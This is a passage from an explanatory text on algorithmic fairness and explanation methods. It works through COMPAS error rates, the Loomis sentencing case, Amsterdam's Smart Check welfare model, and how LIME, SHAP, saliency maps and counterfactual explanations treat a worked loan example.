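A company could truthfully say that a high rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that among people who stay out of trouble, those in group X are more than four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group Y.

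Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of high ratings that prove right, and *f* the false negative rate. The tool correctly rates a share *p* × (1 − *f*) of the group as high risk. For each of these correct ratings it makes (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the share of people with no new arrest, 1 − *p*, gives

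false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *f*)

If *v* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. For example, at the arrest rates in ProPublica's data, 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for White defendants, a hypothetical tool with *v* at 0.60 and *f* at 0.35 for both races would have false positive rates of 45% and 28%. With *v* and *f* equal, the false positive rates can match only if the groups have equal arrest rates or the tool never wrongly gives anyone a high rating. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time, using average scores instead of ratings above and below a cut-off.

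The theorem accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found, but it does not settle whether the gap is acceptable. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is the property Northpointe defended. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova works out the effect of that rate when a high rating brings a harsher penalty. If a high rating added twelve months to a defendant's sentence, then on ProPublica's figures, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than White defendants.

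Both sides also used arrests as the label. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, *p* is too high for Black defendants, and a tool can have predictive parity for arrests without having it for crimes. The health-care algorithm could be defended in the same way, since its scores were equally accurate about cost for both races. Obermeyer and colleagues could rebut that defence because they had medical records, whereas ProPublica had no record of crimes that was independent of the police.

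### A secret formula at sentencing

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story based on the analysis, described scores derived from 137 questions. When academic researchers later wrote that COMPAS used 137 inputs, Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this a serious error, saying that most of the questions concerned a defendant's needs and played no part in the risk score. Northpointe had told ProPublica's reporters that the formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but it kept the calculation secret, so outsiders could not check either account of the inputs.

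ProPublica also tried to estimate the effect of race itself. It calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score when criminal record, age, sex and later arrests were held equal. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes this, based on an attempt to reconstruct part of the formula from public data. The relationship between age and the score appears to be nonlinear, and once the reconstruction accounts for that, the score does not necessarily depend on race. Neither analysis can establish what the formula contains. The error rates by race are much more certain, because calculating them requires no assumptions about the formula.

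Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS scores in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in refusing probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement. Loomis argued that nobody can check a score's accuracy without knowing how the company calculates it.

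In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing. The court reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his number of previous arrests, given as 12. The decision was unanimous, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

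This reasoning covers only errors in the inputs. Loomis could check whether the number 12 was right, but not how much it added to the score or whether the software had calculated the score correctly. *The Age of Secrecy* also suggests that COMPAS scores are often miscomputed. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

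The court did restrict how judges may use the score, which cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raise the possibility that it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need regular checking. A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but cannot tell whether it is wrong about the person in court. The secrecy is also harder to defend when a few published rules, such as those in Rudin's three-line model, can predict rearrest.

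### A readable fraud model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. The national government had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud over six years, partly on the basis of an algorithm, so the city took unusual care over its own model, Smart Check.

Its developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that works largely by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. An applicant who scored above 0.56 would be referred to an investigator, who could demand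 bank records or visit the applicant's home.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

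The choice of measure mattered here, as it had for COMPAS. The model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. But 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged, so by that measure it was harder on the Dutch. The city chose to equalise a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

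To do this, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation, and more weight to cases in which such an applicant had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. It also seemed more accurate than the caseworkers, with internal tests finding a 20% improvement.

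The correction worsened some disparities without the city noticing. The gap between groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that difference, but the city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the model for migrants overall could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

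### What happened when the city used it

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The original model had been biased against non-Dutch applicants and men, but the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

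Part of the failure came from the cut-off, which suited the training data but was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. Lighthouse Reports found the change in direction harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the relative difference would also be 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

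Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another twelve months of testing but accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

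Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers do the initial screening, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. De Zwart and the city's advisory council of benefit recipients objected to profiling applicants by algorithm, whatever the test results. Anyone who does not share that objection would need to compare the model with the caseworkers to judge whether abandoning it was justified. The pilot couldn't provide a proper comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening.

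The Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, still carries the optimistic results from before the pilot, so a reader who relied on it would get the main findings wrong. The entry lists the system as out of use but describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and selecting cases better than staff do.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this, since the earlier tests did not predict the bias in the pilot. But those tests revealed the original model's bias against migrants before the city had investigated anyone because of the model. A longer trial in which the model scored new applications without affecting them might have caught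 the later bias too.

### What each kind of access revealed

| System | What the auditors had | What they established | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care score | Inputs, scores, target variable and medical records | Black patients were sicker at the same score, and changing the label removed much of the disparity | Why Black patients' care cost less |
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests | Error rates and predictive value for each race | What the formula contained, and whether arrests reflected crimes |
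| Smart Check | Model, code and documents, with totals for each group from the city | How bias changed after reweighting and again in the pilot | Why the bias changed direction |

In all three cases, scores and outcomes were enough to measure a disparity but not to find its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could change one part of the design and see the disparity shrink, which ProPublica had no means of doing. Their advantage came more from good independent evidence about the patients than from seeing inside the algorithm. Without that evidence, they would have had only the comparison of costs, which was reassuring.

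Privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applicants' records in Amsterdam. The reporters wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Other governments could copy this arrangement, but it depends on trust, because the audited organisation produces the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

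Lighthouse Reports also obtained the training data, model file and code of another welfare-fraud system, in Rotterdam, as its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* recounts. Its investigation found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city had all this material, but told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

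### What explanations added

The auditors found all of these biases by comparing groups, and did not need explanations of individual decisions. An accurate explanation could even have reassured the people affected. A Black patient might have learned that a low score was due mainly to low medical costs the year before, which would have sounded like good news about the patient's health. The useful explanation was that the whole system was designed to predict cost.

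Individual explanations matter more than average error rates for contesting a decision. Loomis wanted to dispute one score, and the court could not determine whether that score was right from average error rates for thousands of people in Florida. A published formula would have let Loomis recalculate the score, but would not have changed the arithmetic behind the unequal error rates.

Because Amsterdam was open about the features its model used, people could object to particular ones before the pilot. Criticism from the advisory council led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. Reporters with copies of the model could also enter an invented applicant and see how the model calculated the score. Although the city had a readable model throughout, it still needed outcome data to discover whom the model was wrongly flagging.

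Examining a system's inputs can be decisive when it uses a protected trait directly. GeoMatch is an algorithm that helps a Dutch agency decide where in the country to house refugees, partly by estimating their chances of finding work. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes an internal warning that some of GeoMatch's variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved". The researchers Kinan Alajak and Koen Leurs found that education and work experience counted for little, while being Syrian, Somali or Kurdish made a difference. They could raise a serious objection to this without measuring outcomes, but finding out whether it left some refugees with worse prospects than others would require tracking them after they moved.

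## How the main explanation methods work

Auditors can compare thousands of decisions, but someone refused a loan usually knows of only their own and wants to understand how the lender reached it. Computer scientists have devised many post-hoc methods for explaining a single decision.

A made-up loan application shows how the methods differ. A lender's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.40 or more. One applicant has a short credit history and high debt. The lender's staff can run invented applicants through the model, which gives these scores.

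| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical history and typical debt | 0.50 |
| Short history, typical debt | 0.30 |
| Typical history, high debt | 0.45 |
| Short history and high debt (the refused applicant) | 0.10 |

The applicant loses 0.20 for the short history alone and 0.05 for the high debt alone. With both, the applicant loses 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum, because each problem makes the other worse. Much of the disagreement between methods is about how to treat the extra 0.15.

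### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME explains a model's decision in one case by finding the short formula that best imitates the model for similar cases.

The software makes many altered copies of the case. In each copy, some features keep the applicant's values and others take a neutral value. It runs the copies through the model, gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case, and fits a simple formula to the scores by least squares. If *f* is the model, *x* the real case and *z* a copy, the software looks for the formula *g* that minimises

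Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. *D* measures distance, σ controls how quickly the weight falls as distance grows, and Ω penalizes complexity, usually by limiting how many features the formula may use.

The refused loan has only four possible copies, all shown in the table. If they all count equally, the best formula gives the short history a weight of −0.275 and the high debt a weight of −0.125. If *D* is the number of features changed and σ is 1.2, a copy with one change counts half as much as the real case, and a copy with two changes counts about a sixteenth as much. The weights then become −0.33 and −0.18. As σ gets smaller, they approach −0.35 and −0.20, which match what the applicant would gain by fixing only the short history (0.35) or only the high debt (0.20).

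In this example, the choice of σ changes only the size of the weights, but in other cases it can also reverse their sign. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines to a wavy curve around the same point, using different ranges. One line sloped upwards and another downwards. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can safely use because they know where it stops being accurate. A loan applicant who receives a list of weights doesn't know the range over which they hold.

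The user also has to choose the explanation's features and scale. For text, the features are usually the presence or absence of words, and for images they are patches that the software can grey out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". As for scale, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the formula can imitate either the model's probabilities or their log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A weight of 1 on the log-odds scale would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but 0.95 only to 0.98.

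When there are more than a few features, the software can try only a random sample of copies, so a second run may give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling. An analyst can run the method several times to see how much the weights change.

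LIME can reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of the test posts right. LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so the model's accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

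### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between a person's score and a reference score among that person's features.

The calculation starts from the reference, here the typical applicant with 0.50, and replaces that applicant's features with the refused applicant's one at a time. A feature's effect may depend on which features the software has already replaced, so the method averages the effect over every possible order.

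| Order | Effect of short history | Effect of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| History first, then debt | 0.50 to 0.30: −0.20 | 0.30 to 0.10: −0.20 |
| Debt first, then history | 0.45 to 0.10: −0.35 | 0.50 to 0.45: −0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The two values add up to −0.40, the whole gap. They equal the LIME weights for copies that all count equally, which always happens with two features but not in general with more. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

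φ(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Twenty features have more than a million such sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions they considered desirable. They also showed how to weight LIME's altered copies so that the fitted formula yields Shapley values.

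The user still has to choose the reference. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that it is typically the model's average output or the output for a chosen baseline case. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who also has a short history but has typical debt. The gap is now 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the debt receives all of it because both people have a short history. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the main reason for the low score has changed from history to debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example and conclude that both explanations are valid because they answer different comparison questions. They want researchers to report the reference along with the result.

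A less obvious choice is how to represent an absent feature. The software can replace the feature's value with that of one reference person, with values drawn from the whole population, or with values drawn only from people who share the applicant's known features. The last two options give the same result if the features are independent. If the features are linked, the choice can determine whether race or sex appears in the explanation.

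The call-centre company's postcode model, for example, scored northerners at 0.58 and southerners at 0.42, with an average of 0.50. Suppose the company had left the group column in its data, but the model gave it no weight. An applicant from group B who lives in the south scores 0.08 below average. If the software draws missing values from everybody, postcode gets −0.08 and group gets 0. If it draws them from similar people, group gets −0.032 and postcode gets −0.048, because nine out of ten people in group B live in the south, which brings the group's average score down to 0.436.

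One analyst could therefore report that group membership contributed nothing, and another that it accounted for 40% of the shortfall, without either making an arithmetic error. The first result is more faithful to what the model computed, while the second reflects the connection between group and postcode. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, but suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the first. Readers need to know which version the software used to interpret a zero for race.

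### Gradient saliency maps

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to explain a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Its saliency maps show which pixels would most affect the score for a class if they changed slightly.

If *S* is the network's score for "dog" and *I* is the image, the network behaves for very small changes like a weighted sum,

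*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at the image in question

The software finds all the weights in *w* in one backward pass through the network. Each pixel has three weights, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues ignored their signs, kept the largest, and drew it as the pixel's brightness in the map. Bright areas often fell on the object, and the team used the maps to locate objects even though the network had been trained without object locations.

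The user has to choose which class to examine and how to combine the colour channels. Without the gradients' signs, the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. For a loan decision, the user would also have to choose units, because a gradient per dollar of income is not comparable with a gradient per year of credit history.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss the features that matter most. Suppose a lender's score rises with credit history for the first ten years and then levels off. An applicant with fifteen years of history has a gradient of zero for that feature, even if it is the main reason for a high score. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the general problem with someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change this person's mind,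 since a bee can lose a wing, but learning that it has two might suggest a fly.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by describing the smallest change that would have led to a different one. In their example, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires knowing how the model works internally.

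The software looks for an imaginary person *x*′ who is as close as possible to the real person *x* but receives the desired score *y*′. It does this by solving

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second is the distance between the two people. The software gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

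The user has to choose the target score and the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of people's values from the median value), then adding up the results. Each change is therefore measured relative to how much people ordinarily differ on that feature. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

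They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, they asked what would have led to an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an LSAT score of 38.4. The measure they recommend gave an LSAT score of 34 and left the grade average unchanged. For another student, squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6.

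In the same experiment, the explanations for the two Black students included a change of race, such as "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", which revealed that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students never mentioned race, although the same network had scored these students too. A counterfactual that leaves race out is therefore not evidence that the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

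Often several different changes would alter a decision, and one recommendation is to show people a varied selection. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual in two families. Those in one family are concise but may not exist for a given decision. Those in the other always exist, but there can be so many that somebody still has to choose which ones to show.

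### Different advice about the same loan

The lender's threshold for approval is 0.40. Reducing the refused applicant's debt to a typical level would raise the score only to 0.30, so the lender would still refuse the loan. If the applicant's credit history were of typical length, the score would be 0.45 and the lender would approve the loan despite the high debt. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that a longer credit history would have been enough for approval.

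The Shapley values were −0.275 for the short history and −0.125 for the high debt. An applicant who received these numbers might reasonably start with the debt, because people can pay off debt but cannot speed up a credit history. Reducing the debt would improve the score without changing the decision. Fixing the history alone would change the decision, because it would add 0.35 to the score of 0.10. The applicant might miss this by assuming that fixing the history would add only its Shapley value of 0.275. That would give 0.375, just below the threshold, and suggest that both problems had to be fixed. The Shapley value is smaller because it averages 0.35 with the 0.20 that a short history takes off the score of someone with typical debt.

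Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that the problem is more general, because Shapley values usually explain a score, while people want to know about a decision. In one of their examples, three features have Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10, but the feature with 10 cannot affect the decision because it only raises scores that have already passed the threshold.

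Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, is not enough to solve the problem, as the loan example shows. In the table, the four scores stay the same and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Changes that would win approval | Shapley values for the decision (history, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Either one alone | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0.40 | A longer history alone | −1, 0 |
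| 0.48 | Only both together | −0.5, −0.5 |

At 0.25 the applicant needs to fix one problem, and at 0.48 both, but the Shapley values are the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer counterfactuals for this reason. They define a counterfactual as a set of features that would change the decision if they took other specified values, where no smaller part of the set would be enough.

Counterfactuals also leave out factors that affected the score. At the actual threshold of 0.40, the explanation does not mention debt, although the high debt lowered the score. An applicant who waited for a longer history but borrowed more in the meantime could be refused again, since a score of 0.45 is only 0.05 above the threshold. Shapley values are better for showing what counted against someone, and counterfactuals for showing what would have changed the result.

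### Reading a points rule or a set of curves

An inherently interpretable model needs neither method. One common form is the point-scoring rule. The lender's four scores, multiplied by 100, fit on a short card:

- Start with 50 points.
- Short credit history: subtract 20.
- High debt: subtract 5.
- Both: subtract another 15.
- Approve at 40 points or more.

The applicant reads down the card: 50 − 20 − 5 − 15 = 10. Without the high debt the total would be 30, and without the short history it would be 45. The card also shows how the Shapley values were calculated. The extra 15 points are split equally, so the history gets 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 and the debt gets 5 + 7.5 = 12.5.

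Whoever builds such a rule has to choose the features, the number of points, and the cut-offs, such as how many years count as a short history. The cut-offs create jumps, so an applicant with high debt gains 35 points on the day their history stops counting as short.

An additive model with one curve per feature avoids these jumps. Its formula is

score = base + *s*₁(history) + *s*₂(debt) + …

The builder can plot each *s* as a curve, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the score on the vertical axis. Suppose the base is 0.50 and the history curve is at −0.20 for one year, −0.08 for three years and 0 for six. The debt curve is at 0 when debt is 30% of income and at −0.05 when it is 60%. An applicant with three years of history and debt at 60% of income scores 0.50 − 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.37. With six years of history, the same applicant would score 0.45. The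 history curve also shows how much each extra year adds to the score. Amsterdam's fraud model, Smart Check, worked largely this way.

Lundberg and Lee show that in a weighted sum like this one, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is just its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. In the call-centre formula, if the average commute is ten miles, an applicant with a twenty-mile commute gets a SHAP value of −0.01 × (20 − 10) = −0.10 for that feature. The explanation matches the model because there are no interactions between features to divide up.

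Because each feature has its own separate curve, the model cannot capture how features interact. An applicant with one year of history and debt at 60% of income would score 0.25, and nothing in the model could lower this to the 0.10 that the original lender's model gives. The builder would have to add a term for history and debt together, which a reader would need to read from a grid. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that nobody can make sense of an additive model if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction. Some builders add up log-odds instead of probabilities, in which case the heights of the curves are not percentage points.

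### The assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticise explanations that highlight a few features and leave out the rest, such as counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that American lenders must give to people they refuse. They argue that these explanations are useful only under assumptions that people seldom notice. The most basic assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action a person can take.

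A credit history gets longer only with time, so the refused loan applicant learns from the counterfactual that they need to wait. Other features change together. Barocas and colleagues discuss a lender that considers income and time in the current job. Suppose it gives one point for every $1,000 of income and five points for every year in the job, and approves applicants who have at least 60 points. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for two years has 55 points. The lender says that another $5,000 of income would have been enough.

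The applicant finds a new job that pays $52,000. Time in the job falls to zero, the total falls to 52, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant had stayed for eight months and received a raise of only $2,000, the total would have been just over 60. The explanation described the formula correctly, but following it in the most natural way made things worse. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) notes that several definitions of counterfactual dependence become equivalent when features are independent. The definitions can differ when features are linked, as they are here.

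Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring distance by how much people in the training data differ. One lender's data might make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. This applicant needs either $5,000 more income or one more year in the job, so the first lender would treat the two changes as equally small and the second would recommend the increase in income. Neither calculation accounts for which change would be harder for the applicant.

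Advice on how to get a loan may conflict with an applicant's other aims. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance may have good reason to ignore advice to stay in their current one. The lender may also retrain its model while the applicant is following the advice. If the lender offers loans at several interest rates, it has to choose which rate the explanation is about, and Barocas and colleagues worry that it could pick the one that earns it the most.

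Their criticism of counterfactuals is most serious in cases of discrimination. A method that searches for easy changes will tend to leave out a trait that nobody can change, even if the decision depended heavily on it. The applicant could then believe they were refused because of something they could control.

### How far the objections can be met

Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They defend treating features as independent because one use of an explanation is to find mistakes in the data, and a clerk who records the wrong income does not change anyone's time in the job. This defence works well for someone checking a record but poorly for someone deciding whether to change jobs, since that could change both income and time in the job. They add that an accurate account of how features affect one another would be extremely difficult to build and explain. To deal with retraining,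 they suggest that a lender could promise to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, offer the best reply to the objections about what people can change. Before explaining anything, they write down rules for how features can change. For example, a borrower can't alter their age, but it rises by a year if their account history grows by a year. The software then tries the values a person could reach by acting on one feature, changing linked features along with it. The feature's responsiveness score is the share of those values that would win approval.

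In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0. The lender would list only the features that score above zero. If there were none, it would not tell the applicant how to get approved.

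Cheon and colleagues applied the method to public data on 5,842 people with home-equity credit. A simple statistical model refused 56.1% of them. Of those refused, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature and 36.8% only by changing two or more together. The other 22.2% could not have won approval by any change the rules allowed, so no advice about what to change could have helped them. The rules excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone, so the real prospects of the refused borrowers would have been worse.

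The study also supports a concern about models in which an apparent improvement, such as a higher income, can hurt an applicant's chances. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to favour people for earning less. In other public loan data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whom their model would approve only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. The researchers trained these models themselves, so the examples are not evidence that lenders use such models, but they show that an explanation needs to give the direction and size of the change as well as name the feature.

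Responsiveness scores handle impossible changes well, and linked changes too if someone writes the right rules, but they are weaker at accounting for effort. The basic score counts every reachable value equally. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion dollars as a possible loose upper limit on income. If the software sampled incomes evenly up to that limit, nearly all would be far more than a borrower needs, and income would score close to 1 however unlikely a raise was. The researchers suggest factoring in how hard each change is, but this differs from person to person. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could learn it only by prying into people's health, families and plans.

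A list of changeable features also leaves out age by design, so it cannot show that age decided the case. A lender that wants to help people reapply and let them challenge discrimination must give them two different explanations.

Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interest when choosing what to highlight. Lenders could also offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, but many firms would refuse because enough answers would let an outsider reconstruct the model. A lender willing to publish a points rule would not have to choose what to highlight. The applicant with the job offer could have seen that five points a year were at stake, and worked out before resigning that the new total would be 52.

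## What has been proved about explanations and alternative models

For some widely used explanation methods, the fact that a feature added to an applicant's score does not justify the natural inference that more of it would add more. Researchers have proved how badly this inference can fail. Other theorems concern whether a company could have used an equally accurate model that treats groups more equally, and how long it should search for one. How much each theorem rules out in practice depends on its assumptions.

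### Guessing from an attribution

Suppose an applicant's score depends on one feature. The score is 0 when the feature is 0, rises by 1 per unit until the feature reaches 2, and then falls by 1 per unit. With 0 as the baseline (the reference case), SHAP gives an applicant at 3 an attribution of +1, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the baseline score of 0. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the score along the straight path from the baseline to the applicant, also gives +1, because the path has two units with a slope of +1 and one with a slope of −1. If the applicant takes the +1 as encouragement to increase the feature and moves to 4, the score falls to 0. The attribution at 4 is also 0, although the score is still falling by 1 per unit.

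The +1 is correct as a comparison, since the applicant scores 1 more than someone at the baseline. But a model whose score rises steadily by a third of a point per unit would also give +1 at 3, and under that model an increase would help. Someone who has only the number cannot tell which model it came from.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's own function.

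The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, some baseline cases must lie outside the range around the applicant that the question is about. Second, however the score behaves within that range, the class of possible models must include one that behaves exactly the same way there and follows straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Now take a question such as whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's value. Let *s* be the worst-case chance of answering correctly, from the attribution alone, when the score is rising, and *t* the worst-case chance when it is falling. The theorem states that

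*s* + *t* ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0, so the attribution gives no advantage over guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. In the example, if the score stays the same near 3 but is 2 at the baseline instead of 0, the attribution falls from +1 to −1, although nothing has changed for anyone near the applicant. Such changes make it possible to combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution.

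This rules out a common way of using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion might be true, but it does not follow from the values.

The theorem's worst case covers every model in the class, including many that no training process would ever produce, so it does not show that attributions mislead people half the time. The team therefore also looked at averages. In one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the score in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained neural networks on eight public datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing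 in almost every comparison. For users of these methods, this result is more worrying than the theorem, though only one of the eight datasets was about credit.

### Questions that remain answerable

Attributions give the right direction if the model is linear. The gradient is reliable for very small input changes in any smooth model, and in the example it is correctly −1 at 3. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

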